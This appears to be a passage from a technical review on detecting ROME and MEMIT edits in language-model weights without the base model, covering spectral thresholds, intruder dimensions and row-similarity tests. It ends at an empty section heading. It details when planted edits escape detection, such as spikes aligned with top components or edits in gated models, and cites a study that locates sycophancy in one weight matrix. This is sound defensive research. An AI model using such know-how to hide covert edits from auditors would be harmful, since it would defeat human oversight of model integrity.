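All of these studies describe a trained matrix as a random bulk plus outliers. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) argued that this picture fits only small or old networks. It sorted spectra into five phases by how strongly training has shaped the matrix, and added a sixth for training that has gone wrong.

| Phase | Spectrum | Upper edge |
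|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Follows the Marchenko-Pastur law | Sharp |
| Bleeding-out | Random-like, with some values just past the edge | Starting to blur |
| Bulk-plus-spikes | Random bulk and clearly separate large values | Sharp |
| Bulk-decay | Bulk fades into a tail, with some separate values | Blurred |
| Heavy-tailed | A power law fits better than Marchenko-Pastur | None |
| Rank-collapse | A large share of the values at zero | Not meaningful |

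Two networks studied by Martin and Mahoney illustrate the difference between bulk-plus-spikes and heavy-tailed spectra. In one dense layer of LeNet5, a 1990s digit recognizer that they retrained, the eigenvalues (squared singular values) formed a Marchenko-Pastur bulk that ended at about 3.5, with a little spillover up to 5 and a few separate spikes up to about 25. The first dense layer of AlexNet, from 2012, had a similar largest eigenvalue, about 30, but no visible edge between the bulk and the tail. The bulk thinned out into the tail, and the only edge was the one they created by choosing a noise level for the fitted curve. For AlexNet's second dense layer, they couldn't find a Marchenko-Pastur curve that fit even the bulk.

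In a power law fitted to such a tail, the density of eigenvalues λ falls off as λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. AlexNet's three dense layers had fitted exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Across 106 layers from pretrained image classifiers and language-processing models, more than 80% had an α between 2 and 4. These networks all date from 2018 or earlier, before today's large language models. The eigenvalues can be heavy-tailed even when the individual weights are not, because correlations among weights of ordinary size can produce the tail.

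Training settings alone can move a matrix from one phase to another. Martin and Mahoney reduced the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update, from 500 to 2 in a small version of AlexNet. The spectra of its dense layers went from random-like to heavy-tailed. Two unedited models with the same architecture can therefore have very different spectra, and a tester often doesn't know how a checkpoint was trained.

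The main consequence for detecting edits is that no threshold separates signal from noise in a heavy-tailed spectrum, because learned correlations appear at every size. In a bulk-plus-spikes matrix, the edge of the bulk provides such a threshold, since anything well above it is unlikely to be random.

A fixed threshold can flag many singular values that were there before any edit. Suppose a down-projection matrix has 4,096 singular values, and the top tenth of them (410) follow a power law with α = 3, starting at 1.53, the edge for a Gaussian matrix of Llama-3-8B's shape. The number of singular values above x then falls as x^(−2(α−1)), or x⁻⁴, so doubling the threshold to 3.06 still leaves about 26 above it. A spike of strength 3 in Gaussian noise would appear at 3.21, clearly above the edge, but in this matrix about 20 natural singular values would be larger.

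The largest singular value also becomes much less predictable. If the tail values behave like independent draws, it falls between about 6.3 and 9.4 half of the time, whereas for a Gaussian matrix its standard deviation is only 0.0015. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% per matrix, a tester would need a threshold of about 14.5 instead of 1.536. Testing for a gap at the top of the spectrum would also be unreliable, because the largest value would exceed the second largest by at least 50% in about 20% of unedited matrices.

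These numbers are calculated from the assumed tail, not measured on a real down-projection matrix. Real tails are also bounded, and for some layers Martin and Mahoney got a better fit from a power law with a cutoff, which would make extreme values rarer. Still, a threshold that is nearly perfect for one kind of spectrum can be useless for another.

### Is the tail really a power law?

Thamm and colleagues disagree with the heavy-tailed account. They used the Hill estimator, which measures how steeply the tail falls at successive points. For a true power law, the estimate should level off at a constant, but in most of their networks it never did. A goodness-of-fit test also rejected the power law in six of the eight spectra they tested. In their view, the fitted α is useful for comparing spectra but is not a real property of the tail. They favor describing the spectrum as a random bulk plus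 a low-rank learned part.

The two groups reached different conclusions about the same layer, the second dense layer of AlexNet, partly because they asked different questions. Martin and Mahoney compared a power law with several alternatives, such as an exponential, and found that the power law fit best. Thamm and colleagues tested whether a power law fits well enough to be plausible, and found that it did not. Both findings can be right if the power law fits poorly but better than the alternatives.

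The bulk-plus-learned-spikes reading is more favorable to a base-free test. If it holds for a given matrix, the bulk has an edge, random matrix theory predicts reasonably well where a spike becomes visible, and the tester has only a limited number of natural outliers to deal with. But ruling out an exact power law doesn't guarantee a sharp edge, because a tail can thin out gradually in other ways. Dewage and colleagues, who use the bulk-plus-outliers model for transformers, acknowledge that heavy tails make their edge only approximate.

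Even as a descriptive number, α depends on a matrix's shape as well as its training, as Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*. A long, thin matrix has a narrower bulk than a square one, so it looks less heavy-tailed and gets a higher α even if both are equally well trained. For example, the usual method can misclassify an image classifier's last layer, a 512 by 100 matrix, as poorly trained.

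The FARMS correction cuts every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same shape, pools the eigenvalues of the blocks, and fits α to the pool. One test used α to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights deleted, the model's perplexity was 79.4 using FARMS and 96.0 using the uncorrected α. This is indirect evidence that the corrected α is more informative about the layers.

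A model's down-projection matrices normally all have the same shape, so the bias shouldn't affect comparisons among them. But it does affect comparisons with square attention matrices, and it makes a range such as "2 to 4" from other architectures a poor guide to what is normal.

Cutting a matrix into blocks also makes an edit harder to see. If the spike is spread evenly over rows and columns, each block contains only part of it. Its strength within a block shrinks with the square root of the block's share of the entries, while the critical strength for Gaussian noise shrinks only with the fourth root. In 2,000 by 2,000 blocks of a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, a spike would have to be about twice as strong to produce an outlier as in the full matrix.

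α is not a promising statistic for finding a single edit anyway, because it averages over the whole tail. In the hypothetical matrix with 410 tail values and α = 3, adding one outlier at about twice the start of the tail would lower the Hill estimate to roughly 2.99. Ordinary differences in training cause much larger shifts. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) trained small image classifiers with varying amounts of wrong labels in the data. In two of the three architectures, the α of a single layer predicted test accuracy almost perfectly (R² of 0.976 and 0.987). Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, a more recent version of the heavy-tailed theory, treat α = 2 as the ideal value and as a boundary between models that generalize and models that overfit. An unusual α may therefore point to bad data or too much training, neither of which involves an edit.

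### Strong directions that appear in one layer

Some of the most extreme directions that training creates in language models appear mainly in one or two layers. In many models, the vector for the first token of a text becomes hundreds of times longer in an early layer, stays that long through most of the network, and shrinks near the end. Researchers call the few enormous coordinates in these vectors massive activations.

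*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) traced this behavior to the weights. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP block of layer 2 raises the average norm of initial tokens from 3.49 to 932.25. The lengthened vectors point in nearly the same direction regardless of the text. Across 1,000 rows of Wikipedia text, the average angle between any two of them was 3.1 degrees.

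To find the cause, Wang and colleagues approximated the MLP block with a single matrix, F = F₂F₁F₀. F₀ holds the weights of the normalization step before the block, F₁ is the best linear approximation of the gated expansion, and F₂ is the down-projection matrix. They then fed the right singular vectors of F into the real MLP block one at a time, and only the leading one produced an extremely large output. A similar approximation of the entire layer, including attention, predicted the direction of the long vectors to within about 6 degrees.

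This result describes the MLP block as a whole, so it doesn't mean that the down-projection matrix has an outlier in that direction. Wang and colleagues report that for some tokens, the activations inside the block are already extremely large before they reach the down-projection. Even a matrix with ordinary singular values would turn such large inputs into large outputs. To know whether a spectral test would flag the layer-2 down-projection, someone would have to decompose that matrix on its own.

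Some evidence suggests that the down-projections in these layers need special treatment. Wang and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of LLaMA3-8B to 8 bits, which raised its perplexity from 6.2 to 63.3. Keeping higher precision only for the down-projection step in the layers where the long vectors appear and disappear lowered it to 10.9. But the improvement mostly reflects the huge activations entering those matrices, and doesn't show that the matrices have unusual spectra.

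The model relies on the direction. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the input to the layer-2 MLP block, LLaMA2-7B produced random text. In the Pythia models, the long vectors were present after 5,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The effect occurs in many model families, including GPT-2, LLaMA, Qwen2.5 and Falcon2, but BERT doesn't show it, and Mistral doesn't show it for initial tokens.

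A second example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, which someone might plausibly want to edit into or out of a model. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (ICML 2026), Noël examined eleven open instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, sycophancy depended on the dominant singular directions of a single MLP weight matrix. Weakening the dominant direction steadily reduced sycophancy, and strengthening it made the model sycophantic on neutral inputs. Noël's companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points and an increase of 18 points.

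The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behavior was spread across the spectrum and changing one direction didn't work. This was predictable from the singular values of its weights. Noël could also identify the right layer in the other models from the weights alone, using a signal-to-noise ratio computed from each layer's spectrum.

These experiments show that the dominant direction affects sycophancy, but not that it affects only sycophancy, since weakening it too much also changed the model's other abilities. A spectral measure singled out one MLP matrix, and the strong direction in that matrix controlled a specific behavior. This matters for a base-free test because an investigator would look for the same two signs of a planted behavior, and here ordinary instruction training produced both.

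### Comparing a layer with its neighbors

ROME changes only one down-projection matrix, so an obvious test without the base model is to compare all the down-projections in a checkpoint and flag any that look different. This removes the effect of matrix shape and avoids assuming a particular random-matrix model, but it still assumes that unedited layers resemble one another.

Evidence from trained models gives good reason to doubt that assumption. In transformers, outliers vary with depth, so the first and last layers may look unusual compared with those in the middle. Training can also give a single MLP block a specialized function, as in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, or concentrate a behavior in one MLP matrix, as in Noël's models. A down-projection can therefore differ from those in other layers without having been edited. The comparison can also miss edits, because the neighbors of a matrix edited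 with MEMIT may contain part of the same edit.

Comparing a layer with the same layer in related models would be more informative, at least for features that fine-tuning preserves. Wang and colleagues found that the direction of the long vectors was nearly the same in LLaMA2-7B and four of its fine-tuned versions, and they suggest using it as a fingerprint of a model's origin. If a strong direction appears in the same layer of several unedited relatives, training probably produced it. This comparison requires relatives known to be unedited, which a private model trained from scratch may not have.

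## Computing the detection threshold from a matrix's own spectrum

Trained weight matrices depart from the Marchenko-Pastur law, so the Gaussian threshold c^(1/4) may be wrong for them. But the equation behind that threshold depends on the original matrix only through its singular values, so measured values can replace the theoretical ones. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) did this for the layers of real language models and compared the predicted thresholds with the effects of real fine-tuning. It used the original weights and studied fine-tuning updates and synthetic spikes, not ROME edits, so only part of its method applies to a test without the base model.

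### The exact equation for one added spike

Let W be an n × m matrix, with n ≤ m, singular values σᵢ and singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ. After someone adds a spike θuvᵀ, a number λ is a singular value of the new matrix if there are nonzero vectors a and b with

(W + θuvᵀ)b = λa and (W + θuvᵀ)ᵀa = λb.

The spike affects these equations only through two numbers, vᵀb and uᵀa. Expanding a and b in the singular vectors of W and eliminating the two numbers leaves a single condition, the secular equation:

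(X(λ) − 1/θ)² = Φᵤ(λ) Φᵥ(λ).

Its three ingredients are sums over the singular values of W:

- Φᵤ(λ) = Σ (uᵀuᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)
- Φᵥ(λ) = Σ (vᵀvᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²) + ‖v₀‖²/λ, where v₀ is the part of v perpendicular to every vᵢ
- X(λ) = Σ (uᵀuᵢ)(vᵀvᵢ) σᵢ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

The secular equation does not require W to be random. In the two-by-two ROME example, W had singular values 3 and 2, and a spike of strength 5 changed them to 6.71 and 2.24. The squares of the new values satisfy the equation, since both sides equal 0.0291 at λ² = 45 and 1 at λ² = 5. On real checkpoints, Xie and Alanwar found that the outliers satisfied the equation to within about 0.1%.

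### Assuming a generic direction

The secular equation requires the overlap of u and v with every singular vector of W, which nobody knows before seeing the update. Xie and Alanwar therefore assume that the spike points in a generic direction, as a random one would. Each (uᵀuᵢ)² is then close to 1/n and each (vᵀvᵢ)² close to 1/m. The products in X have random signs and roughly cancel. What remains depends only on the singular values and the shape c = n/m:

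φ(z) = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z) · [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

The new singular value is the solution of D(λ) = 1/θ². Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved this condition for large random matrices, and here we apply it to the measured spectrum of one layer. In the two-by-two example it gives 6.10 instead of 6.71, because a spike in such a small matrix is far from generic. Formulas of this type are much more accurate for larger matrices. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) simulated spikes in Gaussian noise. Even at 100 by 200, the squared overlap between the spike and the matching singular vector averaged 0.940, against a predicted 0.939.

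As in the Gaussian case, a solution above a chosen point z₀ exists only if θ exceeds the critical strength

θ̄ = D(z₀)^(−1/2).

Xie and Alanwar place z₀ slightly above the largest singular value σ₁, at σ₁(1 + ε), because φ is infinite at σ₁ and the threshold would always be zero there. They check how much the threshold θ̄ changes as ε goes from 0.01% to 3%. In a synthetic heavy-tailed spectrum with 4,096 values, θ̄ rose from 0.53 and leveled off near 1. In a spectrum with half its values packed within 0.5% of the top, it rose from 0.007 to 0.161 without leveling off, so no choice of ε was better than another. Real layers resembled the first case. The largest θ̄ was typically 2.2 to 2.4 times the smallest in five of the models, and 3.4 to 4.3 times in mixture-of-experts and encoder-decoder models. A tester therefore knows the critical strength only to within about a factor of two, a much wider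 margin than in the Gaussian case.

Detection also depends on how the density of singular values behaves near the edge b. If it falls to zero like (b − t)^α, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the critical strength is positive only if α is greater than 0. For the Marchenko-Pastur law, α = 1/2, and the singular vectors' overlap with the spike's direction grows gradually from zero as θ passes the threshold. For symmetric matrices, *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) shows that the overlap instead jumps to a nonzero value at the threshold if the bulk thins out slowly enough toward its edge. If trained layers behave the same way, an edit just strong enough to produce an outlier would already reveal a good part of its direction.

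### An example with a natural outlier

For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix might have one singular value of 4, ten of 2, a hundred of 1.5 and 889 of 1. The value of 4 is a natural outlier and the others form the bulk. The matrix is square, so D = φ² and the critical strength is 1/φ(z₀).

z₀ can reasonably be set at either the full edge or the bulk edge. The full edge is the largest singular value, whatever produced it. With ε = 1%, this gives z₀ = 4.04. The four groups then contribute 0.013, 0.003, 0.029 and 0.234 to φ, for a total of 0.279, so θ̄ is 1/0.279, or about 3.58. The bulk edge is the largest singular value left after removing isolated outliers, which Xie and Alanwar identify by the gaps between them. Using the bulk edge lowers z₀ to 2.02 and θ̄ to about 1.06.

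| Spike strength θ | New singular value | Squared overlap with the spike's direction | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 0.05 | At the edge of the bulk |
| 2 | 2.49 | 0.80 | Between the bulk and the natural outlier |
| 3 | 3.34 | 0.89 | Between the bulk and the natural outlier |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.88 | Largest in the matrix |

Spikes of strength 2 and 3 are easy to see if the tester looks just above the bulk, and the second singular vector gives most of their direction. A test that uses only the largest singular value would miss both. In a real layer, such a spike would appear among hundreds of natural outliers.

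### Intruder dimensions

Xie and Alanwar were trying to predict an effect that Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues discovered in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues computed the cosine between each leading singular vector of a fine-tuned matrix and every singular vector of the original. If even the largest cosine was below a chosen limit, they called the fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension. A vector can be nearly perpendicular to every direction in a complete set when there are many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, its cosine with each direction can be only 1/64.

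LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and RoBERTa, an older text classifier, while full fine-tuning almost never did. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on math with LoRA, reducing the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the harm that training had done to general language modeling, and lowered math accuracy by only 0.1%. Shuttleworth and colleagues' rough explanation is that a random spike stronger than the largest singular value of W should become a leading singular vector. The critical strength θ̄ refines this condition, since weaker spikes can also separate from the rest of the spectrum.

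*VeFA* (2025) argues that cosine similarity is a poor way to compare weight matrices, because reordering or rescaling a network's units can change the cosines without changing what the network computes. This matters little when one matrix was fine-tuned directly from the other, but it could matter if someone reordered or rescaled the units before releasing the model.

### How well the threshold predicts real updates

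To test the threshold, Xie and Alanwar trained 18 low-rank updates (LoRA adapters) on seven base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each update had rank 16 or 256, so it was a sum of many spikes, and they predicted the threshold from the strongest one. In each of 9,840 scans, they varied the scale of one matrix's update over a hundredfold range. The measured threshold was the first scale at which one of the top ten singular vectors had a cosine below 0.5 with every original singular vector.

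Using the full edge, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices, averaged over the adapters. Guessing the adapter's median threshold for every matrix would have done about as well (83%), because thresholds within one adapter are similar, although computing that median requires the measured thresholds. Shuttleworth and colleagues' rough condition scored 71% but ranked the matrices slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.66 for the full edge.

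Predicting which matrices contained intruders at the adapters' trained strength gave stronger support. The mean AUC was 0.89, so a matrix with an intruder was rated riskier than one without 89% of the time. On six adapters that other people had trained with unknown settings, 81% of predictions were again within a factor of two.

Most of the remaining error comes from the choice of edge. In OLMo-2's attention output matrices, the largest singular value was 3.7 times the edge of the bulk. Intruders appeared at about a third of the strength predicted from the full edge, because an intruder only has to reach the top ten singular vectors and need not exceed the largest natural outlier. The bulk edge ranked matrices much better, with a mean correlation of 0.90, but intruders typically needed 1.5 times the strength predicted from it. The geometric mean of the two predictions was within a factor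 of two of the observed strength for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose that combination after seeing their own results, but the figure was 99.7% on the six outside adapters, which they had not used to choose it.

With the full edge, real updates produced intruders at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. The prediction was too high for 22 of 24 adapters. Using the measured overlaps of the strongest spike, instead of assuming a generic direction, raises the median ratio of measured to predicted threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. Checking all of an adapter's spikes, since any of them might separate first, raises it to 0.95. A ROME edit has only one spike, so the second correction would not apply. The first might apply, but confirming this would require measuring the overlaps for actual ROME spikes.

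Full fine-tuning stays far below the threshold because it spreads its changes over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, the update was spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions. The update's strongest new component was typically 0.5% to 0.8% of the critical strength and was below the threshold in all 420 matrices. Fine-tuning like this is unlikely to add outliers to a clean model. A merged LoRA adapter could easily add them, so it is an obvious source of false alarms.

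### Spikes planted in chosen directions

Xie and Alanwar also added synthetic updates to about 24 matrices of Qwen. These updates resemble ROME edits more than the adapters do, because some consist of a single spike. All had a Frobenius norm of twice the critical strength, so a single spike in a generic direction should produce an intruder once the spike reaches half its full strength.

| Update | Direction | Result |
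|---|---|---|
| One spike | Generic | Intruder in every matrix, at half strength as predicted |
| One spike | Aligned with the top singular vectors | No intruder at any strength |
| One spike | Aligned with the bulk | Outlier at about half strength, but never an intruder |
| 16 equal spikes | Generic | Intruders, at three times the strength a single spike needed |
| Spread over several directions | Aligned with the top singular vectors | No intruder at any strength |

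In the aligned cases, the spike shares its singular vectors with the matrix, so their singular values add. The spike can then produce an outlier by lifting a bulk component past the edge, without adding a new direction, because that component's direction was already present in the original matrix.

A base-free test can use only the outlier. It may detect spikes in generic directions and spikes aligned with the bulk, but it can't tell them apart. A spike aligned with the top components enlarges a natural outlier, so recognizing it as an edit requires knowing the outlier's original size. ROME computes its directions from a key and a residual, and these experiments don't establish which of the three cases its spikes are closest to.

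### Estimating the threshold from the edited matrix

A forensic tester has W + ΔW but not W, and so cannot use the intruder criterion or the exact secular equation, which both require the original singular vectors. The critical strength θ̄ is less affected by the lack of W because it depends only on the singular values, and one spike barely changes most of them.

The full edge doesn't work here because the largest singular value may be the edit. In the example matrix, a spike of strength 4 creates a singular value of 4.30, and the full-edge threshold computed from the edited matrix is about 3.87, close to the spike's strength. The threshold would keep rising with the strength of the edit. The bulk edge avoids this problem because it excludes isolated outliers, including the planted one, so θ̄ stays near 1.06.

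Statisticians have worked on the same problem: recovering a few strong components from a matrix when they can't observe the noise separately. Nadakuditi (2013), in *OptShrink*, showed how to compute the best weight for each component directly from the data, for a wide class of noise. Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020), in *ScreeNOT*, developed a rule for which components to keep. The user supplies k, an upper bound on the number of real components. ScreeNOT then works as follows:

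1. It removes the k largest singular values and replaces them with artificial ones that continue the edge of the bulk smoothly.
2. It computes φ and D from the modified spectrum.
3. It sets the cutoff at the point where z·D′(z)/D(z) = −4, and keeps the components above it.

Donoho and colleagues prove that when k of a matrix's n singular values are spikes, the share of values below any given point differs from the share for the noise alone by at most k/n. For one spike among 4,096 singular values, the difference is under 0.03 percentage points. This is good evidence that a tester can estimate the threshold without the base model, provided the assumptions hold.

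ScreeNOT's cutoff minimizes the squared error of the reconstructed signal and doesn't control the false-positive rate. It drops some components that are detectable but too noisy to improve the reconstruction. For a square Gaussian matrix with its edge at 2, the cutoff is 4/√3, or about 2.31. Any spike stronger than 1 produces an outlier, but only spikes stronger than √3, about 1.73, produce one above the cutoff. Donoho and colleagues suggest that a significance test may be preferable for users who want to count real components.

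ScreeNOT also assumes that the noise has no outliers. A trained matrix violates this assumption if "noise" means everything present before the edit. In the example matrix edited with a spike of strength 2, ScreeNOT with k = 2 would place its cutoff at about 2.2. It would keep both the planted value of 2.49 and the natural value of 4, without distinguishing them.

### An outlier does not identify its cause

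The formula for D also works in reverse. Given an outlier at z, a tester can calculate D(z)^(−1/2), the strength of a generic spike that would produce it. For the natural outlier at 4 in the example, this gives about 3.7, which is a plausible strength for an edit even though no edit produced the outlier.

This mistake is easy to make with unedited networks. Nishikawa and colleagues examined 11 layers from three small image classifiers, each trained on two datasets, and fitted a Marchenko-Pastur bulk to each layer. Every layer had at least 10 singular values past the edge, and one had 226. A different way of estimating the noise level raised that layer's count to 260. A rule that flagged any outlier would have flagged every one of these layers, although they are not down-projection matrices from language models.

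Even a nearly rank-one change to a down-projection matrix can come from ordinary training. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning on chess. The largest change in the model was in layer 19's down-projection, and 89.2% of that change's squared norm lay in a single direction. The comparison used both sets of weights and doesn't show whether the change was strong enough to produce an outlier.

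*Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (2026) argues that a singular-value threshold must be calibrated against a null model before a value above it can count as a detection. The paper uses Gaussian noise as its null model, which may suit an adapter examined on its own. For a complete weight matrix, the null distribution must include outliers produced by training, and θ̄ does not indicate how often they occur.

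## Tests tried on models edited with ROME and related methods

Whether a ROME edit produces an outlier depends on how strong its spike is relative to the rest of the matrix. Researchers have measured this for a few models, mostly while studying why editing sometimes breaks them. Nearly all the direct evidence on finding edits in the altered weights comes from *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later expanded into *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. The results suggest that edits are much easier to detect in two older GPT models than in Llama 3.

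### How strong a single edit is

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, used ROME to insert one false fact at a time and recorded the average size of the numerator and the denominator in the update formula. Dividing the first average by the second gives the spike strength θ. Each θ in the table comes from averages over 1,000 ordinary edits to one model, so it is only a rough guide to the typical strength.

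| Model | Numerator | Denominator | Approximate θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 79.91 | 9.60 | 8.3 |
| GPT-J | 88.69 | 12.78 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.52 | 2.63 | 6.3 |

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a norm of 105.5 for the unedited matrix in layer 3 of GPT-J. The matrix has 4,096 by 16,384 entries, so their standard deviation is about 0.0129. A Gaussian matrix of the same size and standard deviation would have its edge at 2.5 and a critical strength of 1.2. A typical ROME spike is almost six times the critical strength and would produce an outlier at about 7.2. This assumes that layers 3 and 5 have similar norms, since ROME normally edits layer 5 of GPT-J.

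ROME edits in GPT-J are therefore easy to see by the Gaussian standard. Comparing them with the outliers that training produced is harder, and none of these papers lists the matrices' singular values before and after a single edit.

Some edits are far stronger because ROME's original code mixed up two versions of the key, the average over several texts and the key for the subject alone. The two are similar for most subjects but differ greatly when the subject is the first token of the prompt. The denominator then averaged 0.04 in both GPT models, which implies a θ of around 4,000. One such edit is enough to wreck a model. In GPT2-XL, a single edit raised perplexity from 69 to as much as about 26,000.

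Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the same error independently. They made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J and found a distinct cluster whose updates had unusually large norms. Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, which made the norms orders of magnitude smaller. Most of that reduction presumably came from the destructive edits, since the correction makes little difference when the two keys are similar. A tester could detect a destructive edit with almost any statistic, but anyone using the model would notice the damage too, so the strengths in the table are the relevant ones.

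### What thousands of edits do to the weights

A single ROME spike barely changes the norm of its matrix. For example, adding a spike of 6.9 to a matrix with a norm of 105.5 raises the norm to about 105.7. Thousands of edits are much easier to see. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked the weights of Llama3-8B over 10,000 edits and found that the norm of an edited matrix rose with every edit, reaching more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and twice with AlphaEdit. Both methods changed only the down-projections of layers 4 to 8, so a tester without the base model could notice five consecutive down-projections with norms far above those of the neighboring layers.

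Zhang and colleagues did the same kind of editing on Llama3-8B, inserting 2,000 facts with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100, and compared the dominant singular components with the original ones after each round. The dominant part of the matrix, taken as a whole, stayed close to the original in the early rounds and changed sharply after about round 15. By round 20, the leading singular vectors were nearly perpendicular to all the original ones. With AlphaEdit, the leading vectors' highest similarity to any original vector fell below 0.3 over 10,000 edits.

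These comparisons require the base weights, and they involve models that have largely stopped working. Zhang and colleagues do not report the strength of a single edit in Llama 3, and the comparisons give little evidence about it. Still, if hundreds of MEMIT edits leave the dominant part of a matrix almost unchanged, one edit is unlikely to dominate the matrix.

### Where a ROME edit sits among the singular components

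Youssef and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with ROME, one fact per edited model. They kept 100 successful edits for each of 31 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters. They decomposed the edited matrices for a sample of ten relations and measured how closely each component matched the update.

They write the matrix with one row for each activation and one column for each output coordinate, so their rows are the columns of W. Every row of a ROME update is then a multiple of the residual r, so the similarity they report is the absolute value of the cosine between r and a component's output direction. The table gives the averages for the first five components.

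| Component | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The edit is almost always the strongest component of the matrix in GPT2-XL, but in GPT-J it is usually split between the two strongest. If GPT-J's original weights were Gaussian, an edit of strength 6.9 would have a cosine of about 0.99 with the strongest component. The observed cosine is lower, which suggests that the original matrix already had a component of similar strength that either mixed with the edit or was stronger than it.

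The averages alone are harder to interpret for Llama 3 because the standard deviations are about as large as the averages (0.35 for the second component), so the position of the edit probably varies from one fact to another. Adding up squared cosines, which sum to 1 over all the components of a matrix, gives a better idea of the spread. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the first 15 components hold practically all of the edit's output direction in GPT2-XL, about 91% in GPT-J and about 78% in Llama 3, where the first four hold about 62%.

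A ROME edit in Llama 3 usually lies within the first 15 of 4,096 singular components, but it is seldom the largest. A test that used only the largest singular value would therefore probably miss most of these edits. Examining the first 15 components would capture most of each edit, along with a dozen or more directions from training. A tester without the base model can't use the similarity scores to tell the edit from those directions, because computing the scores requires the update itself.

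### Average similarity between rows

Youssef and colleagues also tried a statistic that needs only the edited matrix, the average cosine similarity between pairs of rows. In GPT2-XL, this average was 0.000091 before editing. After editing, it ranged from 0.0055 to 0.0179, depending on the relation, and the largest increase was more than 175-fold. In GPT-J, the largest increase was more than 25-fold, from 0.000194 to 0.0053. In Llama 3, the average was practically zero before and after editing.

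The 25-fold figure for GPT-J is probably not typical. For that relation and two others, the standard deviation is roughly four to five times the average. Each relation had 100 edits, so this suggests that one extreme edit raised the average, perhaps one of the destructive edits caused by the mixed-up keys. For the other 28 relations, the increase was still about 7-fold to 14-fold.

The difference between the models follows from what the statistic measures. Let N be the number of rows, and scale each row to length one, giving ŵ₁, ŵ₂, and so on. Adding up the cosines for all pairs is the same as taking the squared length of the sum of these vectors, apart from the N cosines of rows with themselves:

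average similarity = (‖Σŵᵢ‖² − N) / (N² − N).

The statistic therefore depends only on how far the rows add up in a common direction. A ROME edit adds θbᵢ times the direction of r to row i, where b is the unit vector along C⁻¹k. If the rows have similar lengths and the edit changes each one only slightly, the statistic rises by about

θ² cos²φ / ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm and φ is the angle between b and the vector whose entries are all equal. When the entries of b all have the same sign and size, cos φ is 1 and the rows all shift together. When half are positive and half negative, the shifts cancel. For entries of equal size with a share p of one sign, cos φ is 2p − 1.

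Youssef and colleagues found that more than 80% of the update's rows pointed the same way in the two GPT models, while the split was about even in Llama 3. For p = 0.8, cos²φ is 0.36. With the GPT-J figures of 6.9 for θ and 105.5 for the norm, the formula predicts a rise of about 0.0015. The measured rise was between 0.0015 and 0.0028 for the 28 typical relations. The agreement is good for such a rough calculation and supports the estimate of θ.

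When the signs are evenly split, cos²φ averages 1/N, which is 1/14,336 in Llama 3, about 5,000 times smaller than in the GPT models. If a Llama 3 edit were as strong relative to its matrix as a GPT-J edit, it would raise the statistic by about 0.0000003. In a random matrix of that size, the statistic varies by about 0.0000015 by chance, so it would not reveal the edit.

In effect, the row-similarity test checks for a spike along one fixed input direction, the one whose entries are all equal. Because it doesn't have to search for the direction, it can detect much weaker spikes, but the fixed direction is a guess that is right only for some models.

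The architecture probably determines which models the test works on. GPT2-XL and GPT-J pass each activation through GELU, a function that turns negative inputs into small negative numbers, so most activations in a typical key have the same sign. The same may be true of the entries of C⁻¹k. Llama 3 has a gated MLP block, in which each activation is a product that can have either sign. Negating a row of the up-projection U and the matching column of the down-projection reverses an activation's sign without changing what the model computes. Nothing in such a model favors one sign over the other, so the test should also fail on other gated models, including Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Youssef and colleagues report results only for the two GPT models and Llama 3.

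This measure is promising as a base-free test for the GPT models. Youssef and colleagues compared the edited matrices with the unedited down-projections of every layer and found them easy to tell apart, so a tester could look for a layer with an unusually high value. However, they report only averages and standard deviations, with no threshold, ROC curve, or false-positive rate per matrix or per checkpoint. For GPT-J, the standard deviation across edits for a given relation is often close to half the average, so some edits may fall much nearer to the unedited values than the averages suggest.

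### Deleting top components and watching the output

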